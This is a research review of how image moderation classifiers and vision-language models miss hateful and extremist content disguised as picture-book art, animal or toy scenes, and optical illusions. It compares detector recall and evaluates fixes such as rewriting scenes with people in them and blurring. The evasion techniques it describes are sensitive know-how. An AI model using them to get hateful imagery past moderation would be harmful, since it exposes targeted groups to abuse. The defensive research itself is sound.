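Qu and colleagues grouped the classifiers' mistakes by similarity to find out why AI-made pictures were hard to classify. Artistic depictions and grids of several small pictures stood out. For example, classifiers often missed nudity in AI-made art but rarely missed it in realistic pictures from the web.

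To test how style affects image classifiers, researchers took 40 realistic sexual or violent pictures that the classifiers had identified correctly. They used an image generator to make six oil-painting versions of each, from faint to strong, and also made three grid versions. After discarding pictures whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The three classifiers, all trained only on real-world pictures, generally made more mistakes as the painting style became stronger.

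The classifiers had labelled all the originals correctly, so any change in their answers could only lower the score. Choosing pictures this way makes the effect of style look larger than it would be in a random sample. The steady decline in the score with stronger styles is more convincing, because chance alone would not obviously produce it. Still, 17 originals is a very small sample, and none came from the hate category.

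### How often current tools miss undisguised hate

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026), a study from the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece, provides a more recent baseline. The researchers had a language model turn news captions into openly harmful requests, then gave both the requests and the original captions to five open image generators with the safety filters switched off. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures, with at least four ratings for each. The published percentages imply that about 244 of the pictures, or 16%, contained at least mild hate.

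| Tool | Hate category for pictures | Recall for hate | Precision for hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | No | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| Rekognition (Amazon) | Yes | 6.8% | 100% |
| Moderation service (OpenAI) | No | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The paper concludes that moderation tools have high precision but low recall. OpenAI's results for sexual content fit this well, with 98.2% precision and 30.4% recall. For hate, only Rekognition's results fit, and its perfect precision is based on about 17 flagged pictures.

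ShieldGemma 2 caught far more hateful pictures, but its precision for hate was 22.4%, not far above the 16% or so that flagging pictures at random would give.

This is largely because neither ShieldGemma 2 nor OpenAI's service had a hate category for pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues instead counted a picture as flagged if its score in any category was high enough. If a tool correctly flagged a gory picture that contained no hate, the study therefore counted this as a false alarm for hate. OpenAI's 4.3% shows how much hate a customer would miss by relying on the service, but it is weak evidence of whether the service could recognise a swastika.

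Counting only moderate and extreme hate doesn't change recall much. It rises to 68.9% for ShieldGemma 2 and 13.2% for Rekognition, and falls to 1.9% for OpenAI.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest the tools struggled partly because they were probably trained mostly on real-world pictures. The study did not test this with photographs of similar scenes. The tools also did much better on AI-made pictures of violence, of which OpenAI's service caught 68.6% and Rekognition 63.4%. If the main problem were that AI had made the pictures, the tools should have done poorly on these too.

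A classifier can score well overall and still miss hateful pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety classifiers with human judgements of 400 AI-made pictures. OpenAI's moderation service agreed with the human judgements on 89.2% of them, the highest rate of the three, so the researchers chose it as their main classifier. But agreement on general safety does not show how often a tool catches hate, especially if few of the test pictures are hateful.

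The strongest VLMs do much better than the OpenAI and Amazon services, which missed all 30 of Chu and colleagues' plainly hateful pictures of human beings. GPT-5.5 caught all of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash 97%, Claude Haiku 4.5 83%, Q16 80% and LlavaGuard 70%. At least some of the 30 were racist caricatures, which were presumably drawings. If so, GPT-5.5 can recognise hate in at least some drawn pictures, although an openly racist caricature looks very different from a gentle picture book.

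Any claim about disguise needs a baseline like these. If OpenAI's moderation service caught 4% of cartoons containing extremist symbols, that wouldn't show that the cartoon style hid them, because the service caught about the same share of undisguised hateful pictures. The same result from GPT-5.5 would be strong evidence that something about the cartoons was hiding the content.

### What open classifiers learned to detect

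Anyone can download an open classifier and run it on their own computers, which makes these tools attractive to smaller platforms. The classifiers' developers usually publish the safety rules and describe the training data, so outsiders can check whether either covers illustrated extremist content.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) describes two VLMs that give each picture a rating, a category and a written reason. The hate category bans content that demeans people because of characteristics such as race or religion, or that encourages discrimination against them. It allows education and discussion of historical events. It doesn't mention symbols or extremist groups, whereas the written policy in *SafeVision* names some symbols. A picture-book page showing a hero with an extremist badge might not break LlavaGuard's hate rule, because it needn't demean anyone. The rule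 against encouraging violence might cover the page if the story celebrated an attack.

An operator can rewrite LlavaGuard's rules, and Helff and colleagues trained the model to follow such changes. However, in training they switched off existing categories, for example by declaring violent content acceptable, so the training does not show that the model would follow a new rule against glorifying extremism.

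LlavaGuard was trained on the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection of pictures that people had rated for moral content, and on pictures found through Google and Bing. Some of the web pictures may have been drawings, but the paper describes no effort to include them and says the model would benefit from more synthetic pictures. The larger model caught 91.4% of unsafe pictures in its developers' test, compared with 70% of Chu and colleagues' 30 hateful pictures. The second test is so small that each picture changes the result by more than three percentage points, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the developers' figure when judging how well the model detects hateful pictures.

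Google's ShieldGemma 2 has rules against sexually explicit content, gratuitous violence and dangerous content. The dangerous content rule includes "promotion of terrorism", which is closer to a rule against glorification than anything in LlavaGuard's hate category. It might not cover praise of an extremist group that isn't a terrorist organisation. Operators can supply their own rules, but Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) note in *ShieldGemma 2* that they did not specifically train the model for rules beyond these three.

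ShieldGemma 2's training included illustrated styles. A program combined topics, places, social contexts and styles to make about 10,000 synthetic pictures for each rule. The styles included pixel art and pointillism, which builds pictures from small dots. One example in the paper combines terrorism with pointillism, so the model may have been trained on terrorist content in an artistic style. But that example shows an attack in progress, which looks violent in any style, so training on it would not necessarily help the model detect a picture of woodland animals thanking an attacker.

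Zeng and colleagues report a recall of 91.9% for dangerous content, but they made the test and training pictures by a similar process and did not report results by style. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people in the Global South tried to find harmful outputs from image generators, ShieldGemma 2 rated as safe 55.5% of the pictures that participants had identified as harmful. Some of these may have shown harms outside its three default rules, but an operator using those rules would still have let all of them through.

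Qu and colleagues trained an open classifier, PerspectiveVision, on both web and AI-made pictures. Its hate category includes symbols. It had an F1 of 0.844 on held-out *UnsafeBench* pictures, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. On the five outside collections, PerspectiveVision scored 0.836 and GPT-4V 0.830. On the one made entirely with AI, PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V 0.577, which suggests that training on AI-made pictures also helps with pictures from other generators. The published results do not show whether it helps detect hateful pictures.

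A developer who wants more illustrated examples can generate them, but has to check what each picture shows. Poppi and colleagues generated pictures from deliberately unsafe captions. Of the pictures whose captions were labelled unsafe, more than a third turned out to be safe. If a developer labelled every picture by its request, some watercolours with no extremist content would be labelled extremist, and a classifier trained on them could learn to treat watercolours as suspicious and block ordinary picture books.

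### No direct test of an extremist symbol

The clearest way to measure the effect of style is with matched pairs, two pictures of the same scene that differ only in style. One might be a photograph of a man wearing a badge, and the other a picture-book drawing of the same man in the same pose, with the same badge at the same size. The style gap is the detector's recall on the realistic versions minus its recall on the redrawn ones. If a detector caught 90 of 100 photographs but only 60 of the matching drawings, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

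No published study seems to have tested whether image checkers detect the same extremist symbol in both photographic and picture-book versions. The oil-painting experiment in *UnsafeBench* comes closest, but it is small and provides only indirect evidence.

The experiment used sexual and violent subjects, which usually fill much of the picture. An extremist badge can be tiny, so redrawing could easily remove the details that identify it. Oil painting also leaves the mood of a scene mostly unchanged, so a painted fight still looks violent. A picture-book style adds smiling faces and soft colours, which a classifier may have learned to treat as signs of safety. For both reasons, the experiment could underestimate how much a harmless style affects the detection of extremist pictures.

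It could also overestimate the effect, because the three classifiers were much weaker than current VLMs and were trained only on real-world pictures. A drawing might also show a symbol more clearly than a photograph. A swastika in thick black crayon on white paper could be easier to recognise than a blurred tattoo, which would make the style gap negative.

The *UnsafeBench* experiment also shows how difficult it is to make good pairs of original and redrawn pictures automatically. Only 17 of its 40 originals remained after a check for changed content. When redrawing a small emblem, a generator could bend a line or turn the badge into a flower, and a detector would then be right not to flag the drawing. People who know the symbol would have to check every redrawn picture before anyone could count an unflagged one as a miss.

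Existing data could provide a rough first answer. The realism scale in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study had a separate option for clearly stylised pictures, such as cartoons, posters and illustrations, but the study does not report recall separately for them. Comparing ShieldGemma 2's recall on stylised and realistic hateful pictures would show whether the difference is large. The two groups would contain different scenes, so the comparison could not establish that style caused any difference. Rekognition and OpenAI's service caught too few hateful pictures for the same comparison to be useful.

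## Detecting hateful scenes acted out by animals and toys

A picture-book style changes only how the people in a scene look. Another disguise is to replace them with animals or toys, as the makers of the monkey videos on TikTok did. In *AnimalFarm*, the first systematic study of this disguise, Chu and colleagues measured how readily image generators produce such pictures and how often detectors catch them.

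### How the researchers made the pictures

The study starts from 65 hateful scenes with human characters, aimed at Asian, Black, Jewish or Muslim people. The researchers wrote 35 of them as descriptions of pictures from 4chan. The other 30 are pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a public media library that records where its files came from.

The researchers then replaced the people with a cat, a rabbit, a fox, a pig or Labubu, a collectable toy with a wide, toothy grin. People mostly have pleasant associations with cats and rabbits, but many associate foxes with cunning and pigs with greed and dirt. Labubu has a more human body than the animals, and is new enough that some generators may not have been trained on images of it.

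Each generator had up to three tasks. In the text-to-image task, it received a description, in English or Chinese, of a 4chan scene with one of the characters. In the editing task, it received a Wikimedia picture and an instruction to replace the people but keep the scene. The conversation task began with the same replacement, followed by a second message asking for different poses. Eight generators did the first task, seven the second and three the third. The researchers ran everything three times, which gave 14,250 scheduled queries.

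| Task | Scheduled queries | Returned a picture | Share of those pictures that were hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 8,400 | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Editing | 3,150 | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Conversation | 2,700 | 83.9% | 93.3% |
| All | 14,250 | 92.1% | 95.9% |

Overall, 88.3% of the queries produced a hateful picture. The researchers counted both refusals and technical faults as failures, so the remaining 11.7% is not a refusal rate. If the first message of a conversation failed, they also counted the second as a failure without sending it.

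The figure for conversations is lower because it leaves out the most permissive generators. Only the two Gemini models and GPT Image 2 did that task, and they also returned pictures for about 83% of their editing queries, so the lower figure doesn't show that generators are more restrictive in conversations.

### GPT Image 2 in English and Chinese

GPT Image 2 was the most restrictive generator in all three tasks, but it still produced hateful pictures for 66.6% of text-to-image queries, 68.0% of editing queries and 75.3% of conversation queries. In the text-to-image task, every picture it returned was hateful, so its safeguards either blocked a request or had no visible effect on the content.

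GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 55.8% of the English text-to-image queries and 77.3% of the Chinese ones. For the other seven generators, the rates for the two languages differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's checks may detect hateful descriptions better in English, but Chu and colleagues measured only whether a picture came back, not which check blocked a request.

GPT Image 2 returned pictures less often for requests with a pig (54.3%) than for requests with the other characters (67.1% to 73.8%). The study does not identify the reason, but a pig in a scene about Jewish or Muslim people may look more insulting than a rabbit in the same scene.

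These results don't show that using animals helps users get past a generator's safeguards, because the benchmark includes no requests for the same scenes with human characters. GPT Image 2 might have generated those scenes just as often with people.

### What the detectors missed

For the detection test, the researchers collected 4,370 of the hateful pictures, with at most one per generator for each request (or each message in a conversation). They gave the four vision-language models a definition of hate from *Content moderation*, Anthropic's guide for developers. The definition includes "content that perpetuates negative stereotypes", so it clearly covered these scenes. Q16, the older classifier built on CLIP, takes no written instructions.

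The table compares recall on the 30 human originals from Wikimedia, on the edited versions of those originals, and on the whole collection.

| Detector | Human originals | Edited versions | All 4,370 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

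The edited versions are the fairest comparison with the originals because they show the same 30 scenes. Recall fell by 14 to 35 percentage points when animals or toys replaced the people. This is the closest published research comes to measuring the gap on matched pairs, but the comparison is imperfect. Chu and colleagues advise against comparing recall across their different sets of pictures. With only 30 originals, Q16's drop of 14 points amounts to about four pictures and could be chance. An AI edit can also change more than the characters, for example by removing a detail that made the original obviously racist. Human annotators still judged every edited picture in the set to be hateful.

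The 4chan scenes were even harder to detect. LlavaGuard caught 19.3% of the pictures made from them and GPT-5.5 caught 70.6%. The researchers did not run the detectors on versions of these scenes with humans, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the animals and how much from the scenes.

The weaker detectors' success rates varied widely with the character shown. Q16 caught 66.0% of the pictures with pigs but only 40.0% of those with cats. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 53.1% of the Labubu pictures and 34.3% of the cat pictures. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, ranging from 69.3% for foxes to 78.1% for Labubu. An operator who tested a weak detector only on pigs would therefore greatly overestimate how well it handles cats.

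The five detectors all missed the same 10.4% of the pictures. A provider that ran all five and blocked anything any of them flagged would therefore have caught 89.6%, compared with 73.9% for GPT-5.5 alone. But it would also have blocked every permitted picture that any of the five wrongly flagged.

The two commercial services that missed all 30 human originals, from OpenAI and Amazon, probably did so more because of their categories than because they could not interpret the pictures. OpenAI's service has no hate score for pictures. Amazon's service, Rekognition, has a hate category, but AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists its labels as "Nazi Party", "White Supremacy" and "Extremist", all under the heading "Hate Symbols". A racist caricature without a symbol fits none of them. Rekognition might do better on a teddy bear with a swastika armband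 than on anything in this study, but nobody seems to have tested that.

### Why an animal might hide the hate

Chu and colleagues suggest that detectors rely on human features, especially faces, to recognise a hateful stereotype. They looked for evidence in pairs of pictures that showed the same scene, once with a person and once with an animal.

One pair is based on a racist caricature of an Asian person. On a scale from 0 to 1, Q16 gave the human version a hateful score of 0.734 and the cat version 0.342. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the picture contributed to the score. In the human version, the area around the mouth and chin stood out, along with some spots in the background. In the cat version, the face mattered much less, but a background spot still stood out.

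For LlavaGuard, they used a simpler method. They divided the picture into an 8 by 8 grid, covered one square at a time with a grey patch, and recorded how the model's answer changed. If covering a square made the model less confident that the picture was hateful, that square had supported the hateful verdict. In a caricature with exaggerated lips, the squares around the human face supported the verdict. In the cat version, which kept the exaggerated lips, most of the squares on the face had no effect or counted against it. LlavaGuard's estimated probability that the picture was hateful fell from 0.881 for the caricature to 0.377 for the cat version.

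The researchers warn that these pairs illustrate individual decisions and do not show that every miss has the same cause. For Q16, they picked pairs in which it had caught the human version and missed the animal one. This guaranteed a large drop in the score, so only the change in which areas mattered is informative.

The detectors' training data could explain part of the pattern. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) made Q16 by tuning CLIP on 962 pictures that people had rated as morally bad and 712 rated as good. The pictures came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of photographs that Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*. Helff and colleagues built LlavaGuard's training data on the same database. A detector that learned about degradation and discrimination largely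 from photographs had little chance to learn what they look like when the victim is a cartoon cat.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because Q16 had the narrowest training of the five detectors and still caught more of the pictures than Claude Haiku 4.5. That may be because Q16 looks for anything offensive or threatening, not specifically for hate, and Schramowski and colleagues meant it to over-flag so that a person could check the results. Q16 could flag a gloomy or menacing scene without recognizing the stereotype in it.

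Four of the five detectors had their highest recall on Labubu, the character that looks most human, which fits the idea about human features. The difference between pigs and cats is harder to explain, because a pig's face is no more human than a cat's. Perhaps detectors associate pigs with insults and cats with pleasant pictures. But foxes also have a bad reputation, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini did worse on them than on any other character.

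### Rewriting the scene with people in it

If the animals are what confuses a detector, replacing them with people before judging the scene should help. Chu and colleagues first tried simply asking for this. They gave the vision-language models a longer description of how hate can appear in a picture, and told them to consider step by step whether the scene would be hateful with human characters. Recall rose from 28.8% to 64.4% for LlavaGuard and from 66.9% to 81.4% for Gemini, but only from 76.1% to 79.3% for GPT-5.5. (These figures come from a smaller set of 3,495 hateful pictures, described below.)

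A more elaborate method, which the researchers call depiction reversal, has three steps and needs no training. Gemini 3.1 Flash carried out all three.

A deliberately mild example uses the old joke that Scottish people are mean with money. Three foxes sit in a café. Two put coins on the bill, while the third, in a tartan kilt, looks the other way and holds a padlocked purse.

In the first step, the model describes the picture's layout, actions, clothing, props, background and any text, with little detail about the characters' species. It might write: "Three characters sit at a café table. Two are paying the bill. The third wears a tartan kilt, looks away and clutches a padlocked purse."

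In the second step, a language model replaces the animals or toys in the description with people and keeps everything else the same: "Two friends pay the bill in a café, while a man in a tartan kilt looks away and clutches a padlocked purse."

In the last step, a language model classifies the scene as hateful or not, using only the new text. Anthropic's definition covers negative stereotypes, so this scene is hateful if the definition is applied strictly. Many moderators would allow such a mild joke, but the procedure is the same for a vicious one.

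If the first description had called the purse "a small bag", the rewritten scene would show a man in a kilt whose friends are paying for lunch, and the model in the last step would have no reason to flag it. Leaving out the kilt would be just as bad, because the scene would then mock a stingy man with no sign that he is Scottish. Neither of the later steps uses the picture, so they cannot recover a detail that the first one lost.

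The method missed 255 of the 3,495 hateful pictures. Some of the descriptions had left out small props or background text. In other cases the description was adequate, but the hateful meaning disappeared when the model rewrote it with people in place of the animals or toys.

The table shows results on the 3,495 hateful pictures and 3,650 harmless ones. The study directly reports the count of 3 false alarms. The other false alarm counts are estimates calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

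| Method | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, plain definition | 66.9% | About 10 at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, longer instructions | 81.4% | About 10 at most |
| Description without rewriting | 69.2% | About 170 |
| Description with rewriting | 92.7% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, first stage only | 85.3% | About 120 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, both stages | 97.2% | About 50 |

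Describing the picture before judging it raised recall only from 66.9% to 69.2%. Adding the rewriting step raised it to 92.7% and removed nearly all the false alarms. The descriptions and the judging model stayed the same, so this is much better evidence than a few selected pairs that non-human characters cause misses. However, the result applies to Gemini judging text, and Q16 may fail on cats for different reasons.

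Some of the improvement might also come from the extra rewriting step. A model that rewrites a scene "while preserving its meaning" has another chance to work out the meaning, and may state it more clearly. Researchers could test this by having the model replace the foxes with badgers instead of people. If recall rose almost as much, the human characters would not be the main reason for the improvement.

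Rewriting also forces the model to decide which people the animals stand for. The kilt makes this clear in the café scene, but many pictures have no such clue. Suppose a cat is eating watermelon at a picnic. Watermelon is an ordinary picnic food, but it also features in a racist stereotype of Black people. The model could lose a hateful meaning by writing "a man eats watermelon", or add the stereotype itself by writing "a Black man eats watermelon". The 3 false alarms suggest that it rarely added stereotypes to everyday scenes, but a fair test would need many harmless pictures with props like watermelon.

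### Training a small detector

The other remedy is to train a model on examples of disguised content. Chu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, an open vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. It needs one call per picture instead of three, which would save a lot of computing for a provider that checks every picture.

They trained the small model on 1,338 pictures, 698 of them hateful. In the first stage, it was trained to do the whole rewriting procedure itself by imitating worked answers that described the picture, replaced the characters with people and then gave a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote these answers from the human annotators' labels and explanations.

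The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model answered eight times for each training picture, and the training favoured the answers that earned a higher reward than the others. A correct verdict counted for 0.7 of the reward. The other 0.3 was split equally among following the format, covering a checklist and naming the group under attack. Recall rose from 85.3% after the first stage to 97.2%, and false alarms fell by more than half.

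Pictures from the same scene can look alike, so a random split between training and testing would have let the model succeed partly by memorising scenes. The researchers therefore used 13 of the 65 scenes for training and the other 52 for testing. They also left every Labubu picture out of the training set. The model still caught 96.6% of the hateful Labubu pictures in the test, against 96.6% to 98.2% for the animals, so it had learned more than how to recognise four species in suspicious situations. The researchers acknowledge that Labubu may have appeared in Qwen3.5-4B's earlier training data. A provider could reasonably expect similar results with a new toy, but would have less reason to expect them with a very different kind of character, such as a talking teapot.

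The fine-tuned model caught about 157 more hateful pictures than the rewriting method and wrongly flagged about 45 more harmless ones. That tradeoff is good when hateful and harmless pictures are equally common, but probably not when hateful ones are rare.

### Few scenes and easy harmless pictures

The 4,370 pictures in the detection test come from 65 scenes, or about 67 pictures per scene. A detector that misses a scene with a cat will often miss the same scene with a rabbit, so the results are not independent. The margin of error on GPT-5.5's recall is therefore somewhere between a little over one percentage point, if every picture were independent, and about 11 points, if the detector always caught or missed all the pictures of a scene together.

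The evidence for some groups is very limited. Only one of the 30 Wikimedia originals targeted Muslims, so every edited picture and conversation about Muslims derives from that one picture. The 4chan scenes came from a single message board over two weeks, and the researchers had screened out the subtler ones.

For the harmless pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 everyday, positive or neutral scenarios, which people reviewed. Image generators drew them with the same five characters, and the researchers added 450 ordinary pictures from the web. The hateful and harmless sets therefore differed in almost everything except the species. A detector could have scored well by flagging any animal scene that looked tense, old-fashioned or humiliating, without understanding any of the stereotypes.

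Nothing in the study suggests that the harmless set included satire or history lessons, where mistakes are most likely. Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic about the Holocaust, draws Jewish people as mice and Germans as cats. If a model described one of its pages with people in place of the animals, it might write "armed guards beat a prisoner". The final step might flag that description as hateful if it didn't recognise that the page condemns the guards.

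A better test would pair each hateful scene with a harmless one that looks nearly the same. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) does this with picture stories of two to five panels, in a photographic style and two cartoon styles. In one hateful story, a hunter passes three Black children in a forest and makes a dehumanising remark once they have gone. In the harmless version, a park ranger passes the same children and says it is a perfect day for a hike, so a detector cannot tell the stories apart by recognising the children or the forest.

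Q16 wrongly flagged 8.1% of these harmless stories, compared with an estimated 1.3% of the everyday animal pictures in *AnimalFarm*. A small Qwen model that Leng and colleagues fine-tuned for the task wrongly flagged 5.9% of the stories. This model had less varied training than the one trained on animals, but its result suggests that an estimated false alarm rate of 1.3% on everyday scenes might be higher on harder ones.

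When Leng and colleagues joined each story's panels into one image, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 66.7% of the hateful stories when judging them directly and 80.2% when it wrote a description first. Its false alarms fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. Description alone raised recall by only 2.3 points for animals, compared with 13.5 points here, probably because a story's hateful meaning depends on how the panels fit together, and describing them in sequence makes that connection explicit. An accurate description of an animal scene still mentions only a fox in a kilt, so the hateful meaning stays implicit. The researchers did not test rewriting on the stories, so it is unknown how well it would work on near-identical harmless pictures.

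### From stereotypes to extremist content

The five characters don't include monkeys, rats or octopuses, the animals that real propaganda has used most. In the café scene, the fox is only a stand-in for a person, so replacing it with one loses nothing. But when a racist draws a Black woman as a monkey, the species is the insult. If the clip of the monkey in a pink wig were rewritten with a person, it would describe a woman in a pink wig talking about her probation officer. A model might still recognise a stereotype in that, but the comparison with an ape would be gone.

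In *A multimodal critical perspective on the challenges of automatic detection*, Polli (2025) studies memes that portray people as primates and argues that interpreting memes takes cultural knowledge and an understanding of how words and pictures work together. The published method does not record the original species next to the rewritten scene, but a provider could keep some of the necessary information by having the model do so, letting the last step consider both.

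The researchers chose scenes for their hostility towards ethnic and religious groups, not for extremist emblems or praise of attackers, and the definition of hate they used does not mention glorification. A picture of a toy bear wearing an extremist badge while its friends cheer might insult nobody, so the operator would need to change the rule in the last step to catch it. The first step would also have to describe the badge accurately enough to match it to a reference list. Replacing the bear with a man would help little with either problem.

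The method should be more useful when animals re-enact a real event. The remake of an Islamic State execution video described earlier showed the prisoners as pigs in orange jumpsuits. If the rewriting step replaced the pigs with people, the text would describe prisoners in orange jumpsuits drowning in a cage, and a model with information about the original video could make the connection. But if someone depicted a particular mass killer as a friendly rabbit, the rewriting step would most likely produce an anonymous friendly man. Only details kept from the first description, such as a weapon, a date or a number on his shirt, could then help identify him.

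## Finding symbols hidden in the layout of a scene

People can see both the crowd and the word in the street scene that spells "OBEY" because they notice fine detail up close and the broad pattern of light and dark from a distance or when they squint. Extremists use the same effect to hide symbols and slogans. Some image generators let users impose a shape on a scene as well as describe it, so making these images takes no artistic skill.

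Checking crops of the picture helps detect a small badge, but it is likely to make a symbol hidden in the layout harder to detect because each crop contains only a piece of the shape. If a provider's generator accepts a picture of the shape as an input, the provider can check that picture, where the symbol is plainly visible, but a platform has only the finished scene.

### Hidden symbols in circulation

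Cauberghs found such pictures on 4chan in the autumn of 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. They contained the Happy Merchant caricature, the Sonnenrad (a sun wheel that neo-Nazis use), Hitler, and slogans, including one that blamed Jewish people for the September 11 attacks. In another picture, explosions in a bombed city formed a Star of David.

The ADL later found examples on Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok. One showed women posing in a field that concealed a Sonnenrad, and several used crowds of migrants to form the Happy Merchant. A picture of a patriotic American family contained hidden text calling for a nuclear attack on Israel. A detector therefore has to recognise hidden words as well as hidden symbols.

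On 20 April 2024, Hitler's birthday, a white supremacist group rented three roadside billboards near Detroit. One showed a mountain range with an image of Hitler in it. The billboard company apologised and said the messages had been "discreet enough to make it past the company's filters". The ADL said offline use was not yet widespread. Neither the ADL nor Cauberghs counted how many of these pictures were circulating.

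### Plain symbols and hidden ones

In *Hate in Plain Sight* (July 2025), Qu and colleagues measured how well detectors handle this disguise. They combined 62 hate messages (23 slurs or phrases and 39 pictures of symbols) with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 images.

Three annotators looked at each picture and, if they noticed no message, looked again at blurred and shrunken versions. They judged that 1,571 of the pictures (84.5%) successfully hid a message. In 540 of these, they noticed the message only in the blurred and shrunken versions. The annotators knew which messages to look for, so ordinary viewers would probably miss more at first sight.

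The researchers then tested six classifiers and nine VLMs, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows how often some of them flagged the 39 plain symbols, the 967 pictures with a hidden symbol, and harmless pictures with a hidden digit.

| Detector | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols | Hidden digits (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.2% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Q16 | 84.6% | 24.5% | 17% |
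| Microsoft, multimodal service | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 23.1% | 3.6% | 2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Microsoft, image service | 12.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1% |

GPT-4o scored perfectly on plain symbols partly because the researchers had used it to screen the candidate pictures and dropped those it did not classify as hateful. Gemini 2 and Q16 had no such advantage, but their recall also fell steeply when the symbols were hidden in the layout of a scene.

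Q16 flagged 24.5% of the hidden symbols, far more than the others, but it also flagged 17% of the hidden digits, so many of its correct flags may have been reactions to gloomy or threatening scenes. GPT-4o flagged hateful and harmless illusions at almost the same rate, which suggests the hidden symbol had almost no influence on its answers.

Several commercial services did badly even on plain symbols. OpenAI's moderation service flagged one of the 39 plain symbols, so its 1.0% score on hidden symbols shows almost nothing about the effect of hiding them. Microsoft's multimodal service gives clearer evidence, because it caught 17 of the plain symbols but almost none of the hidden ones.

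Telling the VLMs about the disguise hardly helped. One prompt warned them that the picture was an optical illusion, and another told them to blur it, shrink it, increase its contrast and then look for a pattern. With the second prompt, the best model caught 9.0% of the hidden symbols, while GPT-4o's recall fell to 0.4%. The instructions didn't change the picture the model received, so it still had to find the shape among all the original detail.

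When the researchers asked the VLMs to name what was hidden, the best one identified only 9.5% of the digits, so unfamiliarity with extremist symbols was not the main problem either.

### Why the shape gets lost

Many of these detectors use CLIP or a similar encoder. Qu and colleagues plotted CLIP's output for the hateful illusions and found that pictures of the same scene clustered together, whatever message they hid. A forest hiding one slur would land near the same forest hiding another, and far from a city street hiding the first. CLIP's output for the images was also closer to its output for text describing the scene than to its output for the hidden message.

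This is probably because CLIP learned from captions, which would mention the forest but not the slur. Most of its training pictures also predate AI-made illusions. The researchers could not inspect the encoders inside GPT-4o or Gemini, so this explanation is plausible but untested for those models.

The encoder may not lose the shape completely. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, an open VLM, using 500 pairs of pictures that differed in whether they hid text. They trained a simple program to detect hidden text using only the encoder's output. Given one picture with hidden text and one without, it would tell which was which at least 95% of the time. Identifying the hidden character was much harder. The best scores were 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

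Both findings can be true, because a plot of the encoder's output mainly shows the largest differences between pictures, and a hidden message can make a smaller difference. A detector could in principle be trained to flag pictures that contain something hidden, even when it can't identify what is hidden.

### How blurring reveals it

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. Outside a hidden symbol, the scene's texture alternates between 80 and 160, and inside the symbol it alternates between 100 and 180. The two ranges overlap so much that a single pixel says little about where the symbol is. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives:

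outside: (80 + 160) / 2 = 120

inside: (100 + 180) / 2 = 140

Blurring removes the texture and leaves the symbol as a slightly lighter area. Histogram equalisation then spreads the brightness values over the whole range from black to white, which makes the faint difference between 120 and 140 much stronger. The blur comes first because stretching the contrast of the unblurred image would also strengthen the texture that obscures the symbol.

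Qu and colleagues tried several transformations, and blurring followed by equalisation helped most. It raised GPT-4o's recall from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

Peng and colleagues tested why this kind of change works, using 1,076 real pictures with hidden text. They scored the model's transcriptions from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the correct text. Blurring the pictures without shrinking them raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 39.3, while increasing only the contrast barely changed it (25.9). Shrinking pictures also gives the model less visual data to process, which might itself help. But when the researchers kept that amount fixed at a low level, strong blurring still raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Fine detail therefore seems to be a major obstacle, though having less data may also help to a smaller degree.

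### False alarms on blurred pictures

Qu and colleagues did not report on false alarms for the blurred pictures. Their figures for hidden digits, including Q16's 17%, come from unaltered pictures. Blurring could easily make false alarms more common, since a blurred crowd or a bank of clouds can resemble many things. In 2023, Cauberghs asked how people or software could tell a deliberate hidden message from a chance resemblance.

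Two later studies suggest that the concern is justified. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) tested fixed filters, including blurring, on a mixture of hateful illusions and harmless hidden digits. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless pictures that a detector does not flag. Guessing would score 50%, and no single filter got much above 60%. A detector with 82% recall and 60% balanced accuracy would wrongly flag 62% of the harmless pictures. These filters fed a CLIP-based matching system, so the result does not show how often GPT-4o would raise false alarms on blurred pictures.

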